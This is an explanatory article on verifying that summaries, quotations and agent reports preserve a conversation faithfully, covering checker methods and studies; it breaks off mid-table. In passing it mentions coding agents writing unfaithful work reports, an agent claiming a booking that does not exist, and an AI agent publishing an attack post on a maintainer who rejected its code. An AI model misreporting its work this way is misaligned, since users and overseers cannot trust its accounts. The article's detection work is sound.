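# Checking with a language model whether outputs stay faithful to an earlier conversation

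## What it means to preserve a conversation, and how a model can check it

People and programs often turn conversations that involve language models into other texts. A customer-service system condenses a chat into a ticket, and a clinic's software drafts a note from a consultation. A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, reports what it did at the end of a long session and may also replace its early messages with a summary partway through to save space. Readers of these texts seldom go back to the conversation, so errors tend to go uncorrected. Developers have therefore begun to use a second program, often another language model, to compare the new text with the record and flag differences. The methods come mostly from research on automatic news summarisation, where from about 2019 researchers built tools to measure whether a summary was faithful to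 its article.

A *transcript* is the stored record of a conversation, including any calls the model made to tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, and the results they returned. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the word similarly and distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. For example, an agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A *derived text* is any later text meant to preserve something from the conversation, such as a summary, note, quotation, report or later answer. A *checker* compares the derived text with the transcript. It can be ordinary code, a language model or a combination. Ordinary code performs a *deterministic check*, which gives the same result every time. A *model judge* is a checker that consists of a language model and a prompt.

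Suppose a traveller asks an assistant about a train, and the assistant answers that it leaves at 9:40 from platform 4, costs £32 and is refundable until Friday. A summary of the chat then reads, "The 9:40 costs £32, is refundable and has Wi-Fi."

### What can go wrong

The Wi-Fi is an *addition*, since the transcript never mentions it. If the summary had given the price as £23, that would have been an *alteration*. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call additions extrinsic hallucinations, because they bring in material that the source lacks, and alterations intrinsic hallucinations, because they misuse material that the source has. Much of the literature still uses these terms. Both kinds of error are *commission errors*, meaning content that the transcript does not support. The summary also leaves out the platform number,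 which the transcript established, and this is an *omission*.

The refund is harder to classify. The summary leaves out "until Friday", so it no longer quite matches what the assistant told the traveller. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) has a category for wrong circumstances, such as a correct event with the wrong year, but the date here is missing, not wrong. A workable rule is to ask what a reader of the summary would believe. Someone who reads it on Saturday will expect a refund that the transcript rules out, so the missing deadline counts as an alteration as well as an omission.

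*Contradiction* overlaps with these kinds of error. A price of £23 contradicts the transcript, but the mention of Wi-Fi is only unsupported, so a checker that looks only for contradictions will miss it. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) criticize an earlier list of error types for making contradiction a separate category, because a summary with almost any other error could also count as contradicting its source.

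A summary of a conversation must also preserve who said what. If the train summary attributed the price quote to the traveller instead of the assistant, it would be wrong even though every fact about the train was correct. Ramnath and colleagues call this error speaker misattribution. They also describe a subtler one, viewpoint distortion, in which a summary presents a speaker's claim as fact. The train summary has this fault because it includes "the 9:40 costs £32" without "according to the assistant". Ramnath and colleagues consider viewpoint distortion acceptable when little is at stake, but a real problem when, for example, a bank's agent is talking to a client.

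Researchers disagree about whether an omission is a faithfulness error. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) objects to an earlier scheme that classed missing information as a factual error. Ramnath and colleagues also separate the two. They want a summary to be both faithful, which for them means free of hallucinations, and complete, and they count missing content as incompleteness. They concede that what a summary needs to include depends entirely on the user. In the train example, a passenger on the way to the station needs the platform, but an accountant approving the fare does not. The claim about Wi-Fi is unsupported whoever reads it. Comparing the two texts is therefore enough to establish a commission error, but establishing an omission also requires someone to decide what the derived text is for.

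### Faithful and true are different things

Suppose the assistant was wrong and the train leaves at 9:50. The summary, which repeats 9:40, is still faithful to the conversation even though the time is wrong. Changing the time to 9:50 without saying so would make the summary unfaithful and mislead anyone trying to find out what the assistant had told the traveller.

Research has mostly kept faithfulness to a source separate from truth. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) requires every statement in a summary to follow from the source "without guarantee that the information is true". *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers an intuitive test, which is whether a listener would agree with the sentence once "According to" and the name of the source are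 put in front of it. "According to the transcript, the 9:40 has Wi-Fi" fails if the transcript doesn't say so, even if the train has Wi-Fi.

Adding background knowledge, even when it is correct, is a poor choice in a text that is supposed to preserve a conversation, because the reader cannot tell which statements came from the conversation and which from the summariser. Maynez and colleagues took a more lenient view of news summaries. They had people examine one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and found unsupported content in more than 70% of them. Some of it was correct, such as the year of a London mayoral election that the article never dated, and they argued that such background knowledge is acceptable if it makes a better summary. That may be reasonable for news, though by their own count over 90% of the extrinsic additions were wrong.

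This distinction is still easy to miss. A judge prompt in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) describes intrinsic errors with the sentence "The summary contains misinformation that is present in the original text." Taken literally, this describes a summary that faithfully repeats its source's mistakes, and a faithfulness checker should pass such a summary.

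### Five ways to check the train summary

Every method below needs the transcript. The train summary is fluent and plausible, so a judge that saw only the summary would have no reason to flag it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judge models with and without the source. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Their prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, but even the most expensive judge was less accurate without the source than any of the judges with it.

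Which errors a method can find depends largely on which text it starts from. A checker that looks up each of the summary's statements in the transcript misses the omission of the platform, because nothing in the summary refers to it. A checker that looks for each of the transcript's facts in the summary finds that omission but misses the unsupported statement about the Wi-Fi. The table assumes that every component works correctly.

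| Method | Starts from | Added Wi-Fi | Lost "until Friday" | Missing platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | Whichever text supplies the strings | Caught from the summary | Caught from the transcript | Caught from the transcript |
| Entailment classification | Summary | Caught | Uncertain | Missed |
| Question answering | Summary | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Question answering | Transcript | Missed | Caught | Caught |
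| Claim decomposition | Summary | Caught | Depends on strictness | Missed |
| Claim decomposition | Transcript | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Open prompt | Left to the model | Likely | Possible | Possible |

**String matching** looks for exact characters. A programmer might extract every time and price from the summary and search for them in the transcript. "9:40" and "£32" are both there, so the summary passes. Searching for "Wi-Fi" too would show that it isn't in the transcript. Searching the summary for details from the transcript shows that "platform 4" and "Friday" are missing, but a search for "4" alone succeeds because the character occurs in "9:40". The word "refundable" is in both texts, and a search would still find it if the summary said "not refundable". String matching is fast and repeatable, takes little compute, and suits quotations and figures. However, it also flags harmless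 rewording, since a search for "£32" misses "thirty-two pounds". Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) note in *Faithfulness metric fusion* that exact matching in question answering similarly rejects correct answers that are worded differently.

**Entailment classification** uses a trained model to judge whether one text follows from another. The transcript is the premise, the summary is the hypothesis, and the model labels the summary consistent or inconsistent. Kryściński and colleagues trained such a classifier, FactCC, without human labels. They automatically introduced errors into sentences from news articles by swapping a number, name or pronoun, or by adding or removing a "not". They also made harmless paraphrases by machine-translating sentences into another language and back. On 503 hand-labelled examples, FactCC reached 74% accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, compared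 with about 52% for the same kind of model trained on general entailment data.

The train summary as a whole does not follow from the transcript because the Wi-Fi claim does not. A good classifier rejects the sentence, but a verdict alone doesn't show which part is unsupported. A variant of FactCC also marks the suspect words. It is less certain that a classifier would catch the missing condition in the refund example. None of FactCC's artificial errors drops a condition, and its training data even included random deletions of single words as noise that the classifier was supposed to tolerate. Small entailment models remain useful where a text stays close to its source. Kumar and colleagues found that one such model caught 92.7% of errors in this setting, against 91.5% for a model judge, with a quarter fewer false positives. On summaries, which paraphrase, the entailment model's balanced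 accuracy fell to 0.522, close to chance.

**Question answering** means asking the same questions of both texts and comparing the answers. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) describes a version called QAGS. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, a model writes a question for each, and another model answers the questions from each text. The train example might produce three questions. The answers to "Which train is it?" and "What does it cost?" are the 9:40 and £32 in both texts. The answer to "What does it have on board?" is Wi-Fi in the summary, but the transcript has no answer. "Refundable" is an adjective, so it may not produce a question.

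Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions drawn from the source. Their score has two halves. Precision is the average match between the answers to the summary's questions, here (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.67. Recall is the share of the source's questions that the summary can answer, with each question weighted by importance:

recall = sum of (weight × probability that the summary contains an answer) / sum of weights

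The transcript yields four questions, about the time, the platform, the price and the refund deadline. The summary answers two, so with equal weights recall is 0.5. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 0.5 / (0.67 + 0.5), or about 0.57. The weights come from a model that has learned which questions human-written summaries tend to answer. If it gave the platform a weight of 0.2 and everything else 1, recall would rise to 2 / 3.2, or about 0.63. The weights therefore reflect an assumption about what a summary is for, and that assumption comes from one collection of news summaries. Recall also checks only that the summary gives some answer to each question. A summary that wrongly put the train on platform 6 would get full recall credit for that question, and only the precision score would reflect the error.

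Scialom and colleagues also compared each half alone with human ratings. Scores based on questions from the summary correlated at 0.47 with ratings of consistency and at 0.22 with ratings of relevance, meaning how well the summary kept to the important content. Scores based on questions from the source correlated at 0.31 with consistency and 0.38 with relevance, so each half was the better measure of one quality.

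**Claim decomposition** splits a text into single statements and judges each one. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) calls these statements atomic facts and defines the score as the share of them that a given source supports. The train summary contains four: the train leaves at 9:40, it costs £32, it is refundable, and it has Wi-Fi. A lenient judge accepts three, for a score of 75%. A strict judge also rejects the refund claim, which lowers the score to 50%. *FActScore* assumes that nobody could dispute whether a source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not conflict with itself. It uses biographies checked against Wikipedia partly because these fit the assumptions fairly well. Conversations fit them badly; for example, an assistant may say the train leaves at 9:40, then change the time to 9:50 after an objection. A checker that doesn't know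 which statement came last would find support for both times.

Splitting also removes context. The checker can't look up "It is refundable" until it works out what "it" refers to. Rashkin and colleagues include this step in their definition. Before judging "he was 25 years old", an annotator works out from the preceding turns that "he" is George Harrison and that the sentence is about the release date of his album.

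Min and colleagues note that their score measures precision, not recall, and that a text with fewer facts may score higher. Deleting everything except the price would give the train summary a score of 100%. Omissions can be measured by also splitting the transcript into facts and checking whether the summary includes each one. The transcript's facts are the departure at 9:40, platform 4, the £32 fare, the possibility of a refund and the Friday deadline. The summary covers three of the five. The refund and its deadline are listed separately because the summary would only partly match a single entry such as "refundable until Friday", which would make it harder to judge. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge looking for errors kept 98% of its recall when it saw only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims. A search for omissions needs more of the source, because a fact that the summary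 dropped may not be near any of its claims.

**The open prompt** gives a language model both texts and asks whether anything is wrong or missing. It is the easiest method to set up and the hardest to predict. The model will probably notice the Wi-Fi, a visible phrase it can look up, and it may notice the refund. But the prompt doesn't make it check the transcript fact by fact, and if it passes over the platform, nobody can tell whether it missed the omission or judged it unimportant. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that judges with such prompts did far worse on missing facts in clinical notes than on added or altered ones, and that listing the transcript's facts first recovered part of the loss. Some prompts exclude omissions altogether. One in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) asks for all factual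 inconsistencies but tells the model to ignore other mistakes, "such as omission", so a clean result from it doesn't show whether the platform was left out.

### Scoring a checker

Researchers test a checker on texts that people have already labelled. *Recall* is the share of faulty texts it flags, the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound texts it flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries are faulty, and a checker flags 16 of those 20 along with 8 of the 80 sound ones. Its recall is 80%, its false-alarm rate is 10%, and its precision is 67%, because 16 of its 24 flags are correct. In QuestEval and FActScore, recall instead means how much of the source a summary covers.

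*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.73 for the faulty class. With the sound summaries as the target class, it is 0.92. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the two, 0.83 here, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. A checker that approved all 100 summaries would have 80% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.44.

The human labels need a measure as well, because people disagree about what counts as preserved. *Cohen's kappa* corrects the agreement between two raters for the agreement that chance would produce:

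kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each answer "preserved" for 80 of 100 summaries and agree on 90. If they answered independently at those rates, they would both say "preserved" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of cases and both say "not preserved" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Correcting for chance lowers the score sharply when errors are rare. Pagnoni and colleagues had three annotators decide whether each sentence of a summary was factual. On average, 91% of the annotators agreed with the majority, but a version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.58.

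*EJAI* (2026), which describes a system where AI personas debate the environmental effects of data centres, shows how raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. On 185 claims, the older model GPT-4o agreed with human raters 90.0% of the time about whether the evidence supported a claim, and GPT-6 Astra agreed 85.1% of the time. The human raters agreed with one another 88.6% of the time. The human labels were "unsupported" for only 9.5% of claims, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with them 90.5% of the time. GPT-4o flagged 3.8% of claims and GPT-6 Astra flagged 13.5%. Kappa calculated from these rates is roughly 0.20 for GPT-4o, 0.27 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.33 between the humans. GPT-4o therefore doesn't lead on kappa, though the sample is too small to rank the models with any confidence.

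### From word overlap to prompted judges

Until about 2019, the usual automatic scores for summaries counted shared words. ROUGE, the most common, measures how many word sequences from a human-written reference reappear in the machine's version. Wang and colleagues point out that adding a single "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but barely changes the score, because nearly all the words stay the same. In 2019, FactCC used a trained classifier instead. In 2020, QAGS and a similar method, *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab), used question answering. On one set of news summaries, QAGS correlated with human judgements at 0.55, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap score. On a set with heavier paraphrasing, the correlation for QAGS was only 0.17. QuestEval added questions generated from the source in 2021. In 2023, FActScore checked single facts rather than whole sentences, and *ChatGPT as a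 Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) used a general chatbot with no special training, prompting it either for a yes or no or for step-by-step reasoning first.

Current checkers still prompt a model, but they have it follow the older procedures. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) names FactCC and FActScore as precedents. Its detector picks out the claims in an agent's report, compares each with the session record and returns the evidence. It reached a macro-F1 of 93%, about 13 points above a baseline that received the same records and was asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Anthropic's advice on research agents includes both directions of checking, pairing groundedness checks, which test whether sources support the claims, with coverage checks, which test whether the answer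 includes the key facts.

Gorischek's *Knowledge Compressor*, a prototype from GitHub's research group, shortens technical documents and checks whether each draft preserves the facts by having a model answer questions taken from the original, much as programmers use unit tests. A model can sometimes answer correctly by guessing or from general knowledge, even when the draft has lost the fact, so Gorischek evaluates the system on facts too recent or too artificial for the model to know.

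The unsettled questions mostly concern omissions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) trains a model on old clinician-written summaries to learn which sentences of a medical record doctors tend to keep, an idea similar to QuestEval's weights. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in the source and measures how much this alters the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. In the train example, changing the platform to 7 in the transcript should hardly affect the summary's probability, because the summary never mentioned a platform, whereas changing the fare to £45 should make "£32" much less likely. The measurement still depends on how a summary words a fact as well as on whether the fact is there, which Karkehabadi and colleagues regard as the main problem left to solve.

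## Quotations checked against what was actually said

Quotation marks indicate the speaker's exact words. A quotation is therefore the easiest kind of derived text to check, because its words are either in the source or not. In 2026, a technology site and a book author both had to admit publicly that they had skipped this check.

On 13 February, Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib. He had rejected code from an AI agent, and a post attacking him then appeared on the agent's website. The article quoted Shambaugh's blog at some length. Shambaugh replied in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had written none of the quoted sentences and that Ars had never contacted him. Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reports that readers noticed too, including some in Ars's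 own community. Ars took the article down the same day. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, later confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations and wrote that "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said," in a note reproduced by 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had invented the quotations because it couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI agents. The reporter, Benj Edwards, gave a different explanation in a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. He said he was ill with a fever and tried an experimental tool meant to extract verbatim passages. The tool refused because the post mentioned harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase, mistook it for Shambaugh's own words and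 did not compare it with the post. By his account, ChatGPT produced different sentences even though the real ones were in its input.

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth, came out in May. Five days later a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of one quotation, which the book attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US defence research agency. The newspaper also asked people named in the book whether they had said the words attributed to them. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the sections the newspaper reviewed. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) later wrote that 26 quotations did not hold up. The notes to a November interview, The Jordan Harbinger Show's *How AI Reshapes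 Reality (and Our Trust in It)* (2026), give the number as about 20.

About 30 people had worked on the book, and it had been through five rounds of editing. Rosenbaum writes that the editing caught clumsy errors, such as dead links and unsourced quotations, but missed some that read smoothly. He also says that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, checking an early draft would not have been enough, because a quotation that was correct then could have changed before printing.

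The errors also differed in how they could be checked. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to one of her books were not in it, which a search of the book would have shown. A quotation from Meredith Broussard was genuine, but it came from a 2023 radio interview, not the book Rosenbaum cited. The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognised the first half of a quotation but not the second. The journalist Kara Swisher said she had never said the words attributed to her. No program could have established that, because no text contains everything she has said or written. Quotations from a conversation with a language model are easier to check, because the transcript normally contains everything either party said.

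### Matching in tiers

The simplest test is whether the quotation occurs in the transcript as a *substring*, an unbroken run of identical characters. This test is too strict for ordinary use. Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) found this in *GRACE*, where they had a model answer questions about Canadian statutes and quote the provisions it relied on. The model often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied and left out the text between them. Lawyers routinely quote this way, but a substring test would have classed these quotations as fabrications.

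Xu and colleagues therefore sort quotations into tiers, from an exact match to no match. Suppose an assistant told a traveller, "The 9:40 leaves from platform 4, at the far end of the station, and is not refundable after Friday." Five quotations of this sentence would fall into the tiers as follows.

| Quotation | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "leaves from platform 4, at the far end of the station" | Exact | The same characters occur in the transcript |
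| "leaves from Platform 4" | Normalised | It matches once the program ignores capitals |
| "leaves from platform 4 … and is not refundable after Friday" | Elided | Both fragments occur |
| "leaves from platform 4 … and costs £32" | Partial | Only one of the two fragments occurs |
| "departs from the fourth platform" | Unsupported | Nothing matches |

The program starts with the exact test. If that fails, it *normalises* both texts by removing differences that don't affect the wording, then searches again. Xu and colleagues first collapse spaces and line breaks and strip formatting marks, then ignore quotation marks, section notes and closing punctuation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, also ignore capitalisation and minor differences in symbols. Removing too much can create false matches. For example, a program that deletes all punctuation will match "£3.20"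 to "£320".

If the normalised text still doesn't match, the program splits the quotation where words are missing and searches for each fragment separately. Xu and colleagues call the quotation an elision if every fragment occurs, partial if at least half do, and unsupported otherwise. They discard any item with a partial or unsupported quotation. McIntyre's half-genuine quotation would count as partial, and a reader ought to look at it because the genuine half makes the rest more believable.

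The choice of tier noticeably changes how many quotations pass. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on their data and collected 344 quotations from its answers to new questions. Of these, 68.9% matched the statute exactly or after adjusting for spaces, and 80.2% were traceable to it once the looser tiers were included. The stricter test alone would have rejected 107 quotations, 39 of which were traceable. When Xu and colleagues withheld the statute, the same model still produced 273 quotations, but 83.2% could not be traced.

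The last row of the table is a fair paraphrase whose only fault is the quotation marks. McIntyre made the same point about the phrase he didn't recognise: "One might say that about my work, without the quotation marks." *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such errors, records that in 2026 the New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation. A checker should therefore report an unsupported quotation as a failure of wording and leave open whether the content is right. Removing the quotation marks is often enough to fix the error.

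### When the words match and the reader is still misled

Each looser tier lets in new errors, and elision is the riskiest. If the assistant said "is not refundable after Friday", the quotation "is … refundable after Friday" passes because both fragments occur in the original sentence. As simple precautions, a program can require the fragments to appear in the right order and close together, refuse fragments of one or two words, and print the omitted text beside the quotation. Here, printing the omitted "not" would reveal the error immediately.

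An exact match can also mislead. Suppose the traveller asks, "So it's refundable after Friday?" and the assistant says no. A summary that quotes the assistant as saying "it's refundable after Friday" passes the exact-match test, even though the traveller said those words. Since a transcript labels each turn, the program can search only the turns of the speaker named in the summary. That catches most such errors but misses some, because assistants often repeat a user's words before answering.

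String matching can't detect when a quotation has lost its context. If the traveller wrote, "If it's cheaper than the coach, book the 9:40," then "book the 9:40" is an exact quotation from the right speaker, but it turns a conditional request into an unconditional one. The program can at least show the whole sentence around each match, so that a person or a model judge can decide whether the missing part changes the meaning.

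### Finding a quotation in a long transcript

These tests assume that the quotation and the transcript use the same words. The words can legitimately differ, for instance when the transcript comes from speech recognition and the quotation from an edited official record. McCammon (2025), in *TimeStampEval*, tested language models on this problem while building an automated podcast about the US Congress. The podcast takes quotations from the Congressional Record, the official account of debates, and its software must find when each was spoken in the audio. A model received a quotation and a machine transcript of a day's debate, which ran to 2,800 sentences, or about 120,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It had to return the passage's start and end times to the millisecond.

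The main test covered six models from 2025: GPT-5 with its mini and nano versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. When the transcript was in its original data format, putting the quotation before the transcript instead of after it raised accuracy by about 14 to 16 percentage points for passages of two to five sentences, and by about 3 points for single sentences. The average response time fell from 21.2 to 14.4 seconds. A plausible reason is that a model processes text in order, so with the quotation first it can look for a match as it goes through the transcript. McCammon also found that placing each sentence before its timestamps helped, largely by reducing answers that were one sentence off.

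McCammon then altered the quotations slightly, for example by writing "U.S." where the transcript had "United States". Accuracy on these *fuzzy* matches was 4 to 10 points lower on average. To improve it, McCammon used RapidFuzz, a software library that scores how similar two strings are, to pick out a short stretch of the transcript, and gave the model only that stretch. Accuracy rose by 4 to 50 points, most for the weaker models. The average cost of a correct answer fell from about 5.5 cents to less than half a cent, mainly because the model processed about 99% fewer sentences.

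The results most relevant to catching invented quotations come from tests with quotations that weren't in the transcript. Across ten transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly marked 95% to 100% of these as absent. In a smaller test, the GPT-5 models never returned a time for a missing quotation. These are good results, but at the 95% rate, checking 26 invented quotations would still produce about one false match.

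McCammon advises against using a language model to check quotations that should be verbatim, because string search finds them without error, faster and at lower cost. McCammon ran models on exact matches only to measure the effects of layout and length. With the best layout and some reasoning before the answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash located 95% to 96% of exact passages. On much longer transcripts, its accuracy fell to about 84% at 900,000 tokens, a length that string search handles easily. Newer models would presumably do better, but they could at most match string search's accuracy.

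Another reason to keep models out of the final comparison is that verifying a quotation requires noticing the small changes that a search for reworded passages must tolerate. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from American legal briefs. They created misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, for example changing "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". An agent running GPT-5, which had to look up the court opinions itself, caught 95.2% of the misquotations. Across all five kinds of planted error, its recall was 84.4% and its F1 was 55.0%, which imply that only about four in ten of its flags were correct. Once the opinion is on file, code that compares the two strings will find every substituted word. Fuzzy search is still useful for locating the nearest passage when an exact search fails,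 so that the program can show a reader what changed.

### Whether the quotation supports the claim

Texts that preserve a conversation more often make claims in their own words and use quotations as evidence. A checker then has to verify both that the quotation exists and that it supports the claim next to it. Zhang and colleagues measured the two separately. They gave fourteen models 222 invented clinical questions, along with relevant sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Code checked whether each quotation occurred in the cited section, allowing for text normalisation and omitted words. A judge model then used the question, the claim and its quotations to classify the quotations as fully supporting, partly supporting, not supporting or contradicting the claim.

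Most of the models could quote accurately. Every quotation from claude-opus-5 passed the code check, and 98.0% of its claims had at least one quotation. But its quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. Nearly all the other claims had partial support. For example, the quotation "costs £32" supports only part of the claim that the train costs £32 and is refundable until Friday.

Zhang and colleagues then searched the same guideline sections for better quotations for the claims that had not passed. The last column of the table includes the claims that passed with a new quotation. All figures are percentages of a model's claims.

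| Model | Has a verbatim quotation | Fully supported by its quotations | Fully supported after the new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| kimi-k3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

The guidelines supported most of what claude-opus-5 and kimi-k3 wrote, so their usual problem was a poorly chosen quotation. The same is likely when checking a summary against a transcript. A claim may still be faithful to the conversation when its quotation doesn't support it, so the next step is to search the transcript again before calling the claim an error.

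The judge in this study was given only the quotations from the source. That suited the study's purpose, which was to find out whether a busy clinician could verify a claim on the spot, but it meant the judge could not detect lost context. Given only "book the 9:40", it would rate the claim that the traveller had ordered a booking as fully supported, whatever else the traveller had said. A judge of conversations should be given at least the turns around each quotation.

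### Making the checker quote

A model judge can misreport a transcript, just as a summariser can. One safeguard is to make the judge support every claim about the transcript with a quotation, and to have code search the transcript for each one. If the quoted words aren't there, the program discards the finding or asks the judge again. Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models, also has its judge quote the transcript.

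Su, Liu and Hu (2026) used this rule in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, which tested whether a model can predict a person's decisions from an interview. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and the participants then answered 25 questions about moral and practical dilemmas. GPT-5 tried to predict their answers from the transcripts. It was right 40.0% of the time, about the same as with no information about the person (39.2%) or with always guessing the other participants' most common answer (40.7%).

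To find out why, Su and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the transcripts twice. The first audit covered 453 wrong predictions and gave the auditor the person's real answer. That answer could have led it to read evidence into the interview, so the second audit gave it only the transcript and the question, for all 782 combinations of participant and multiple-choice question. Both audits required a verbatim quotation for every claim about a transcript. Code checked the quotations and found no violations in either audit.

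That result rules out invented evidence, but the auditor could still misinterpret real evidence. In the blind audit, it also recorded which answer the evidence favoured. Where it found relevant evidence, that answer matched the participant's own choice less often than the majority answer did, so the quotations were a poor guide to what people would decide.

The main finding is that for 85% of the wrong predictions, the auditor reported that nothing in the transcript distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. No quotation can back this finding, because a quotation can prove that a passage exists but not that no relevant passage exists. An auditor could therefore overlook a relevant passage without breaking any rule. To address this, Su and colleagues had a second model, from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, repeat the labelling without seeing the first auditor's labels. Agreement between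 the two makes an oversight less likely, although both could miss the same passage.

A model checking a summary can't quote the transcript to prove that a claim was added, because there is no passage to quote. Instead, the checker can be required to quote support for every claim it accepts and flag the rest. If a summary includes a departure time, a price and Wi-Fi, but the assistant never mentioned Wi-Fi, the checker can find quotations for the first two and will flag the third. If it overlooks a supporting passage, it will raise a false alarm, which a person can clear by finding the line. A checker that needs quotations only for its objections will accept the Wi-Fi claim.

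## Summaries of dialogues and meetings

Most summaries of a conversation contain few quotations, so a checker has to compare meanings instead of matching text. This is harder with a conversation than with an article, because no single author has put the facts in order. Suppose three colleagues are planning a product launch. Ana asks whether it can move to May, Ben replies, "Only if legal agrees," and ten minutes later Chloe mentions that legal agreed last week. No single turn supports the sentence "The launch can move to May," so the checker has to combine all three. Ben gives the budget as £40,000 and then corrects himself to £14,000. A search would find both figures, so the checker has to recognise that the second replaces the first. When Ben tells Ana, "I'll send you the list," the checker has to identify the speaker and the listener to work out who will send the list to whom. Chloe says,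 "We could drop the mobile version," and nobody responds. A summary that says the team decided to drop it is wrong, even though nearly all its words come from the meeting.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), which catalogues the errors of meeting assistants, calls this last error overstated decision finality. It also lists a related error, the fabricated action item, where a general discussion becomes a task with an owner or a due date. *GADR* (2026) reports a real case in which an agent read the transcripts of five software-design meetings and wrote formal records of the decisions. Its 17 records covered about 18 of the 23 decisions that senior developers had found, but it sometimes recorded a tentative discussion as an accepted decision. In two of the meetings, the agent also recorded decisions that the developers had missed but the transcript supported.

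### Errors of speakers and turns

In DIAL-SUMMER, Ramnath and colleagues added errors specific to summaries of conversations to earlier lists of error types, and sorted all the types into two levels. Dialogue-level errors concern who spoke, in what order, and whose viewpoint the summary takes. Turn-level errors concern what a speaker said.

Ramnath and colleagues found many summaries that moved a user's later requirement into the opening question. In one example, a user asks for some fun shows, and the assistant suggests one on Netflix. The user then explains that they have only Peacock, a different streaming service. The summary begins with the user asking for shows on Peacock, so the assistant seems to have ignored the request. A company that rated its support agents from such summaries would mark them down unfairly. Claim decomposition could easily miss the error, because the user did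 want shows on Peacock and the assistant did suggest one on Netflix.

The dataset consists of 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long, with summaries by Llama 3.3 70B. Two in-house annotators checked every summary for each type of error, answering yes or no, marking the sentences at fault and giving their reasons. Ramnath and colleagues then broke ties and corrected the labels. They don't report how often the annotators agreed, so it is hard to tell how much of a judge's apparent error is a dispute about the label.

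Of the 192 summaries, 70.3% had at least one commission error other than viewpoint distortion, 20.8% had viewpoint distortion, and 29.7% skipped at least one turn. Invented material tended to come at the end, where the summariser often added a comment about what a speaker had meant. The skipped turns were mostly in the middle of the conversation.

### Which errors the judges found

Ramnath and colleagues tested four judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote a separate prompt for each type of error, with a definition and worked examples. The judge had to reason about each sentence of the summary before labelling it "YES" or "NO". For missed turns, it labelled each turn of the conversation instead. They ran each prompt five times, combined the answers, and counted a summary as faulty if any sentence was. The table gives balanced accuracy for whole summaries in percent, so guessing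 would score 50.

| Error | Level | What the summary does | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
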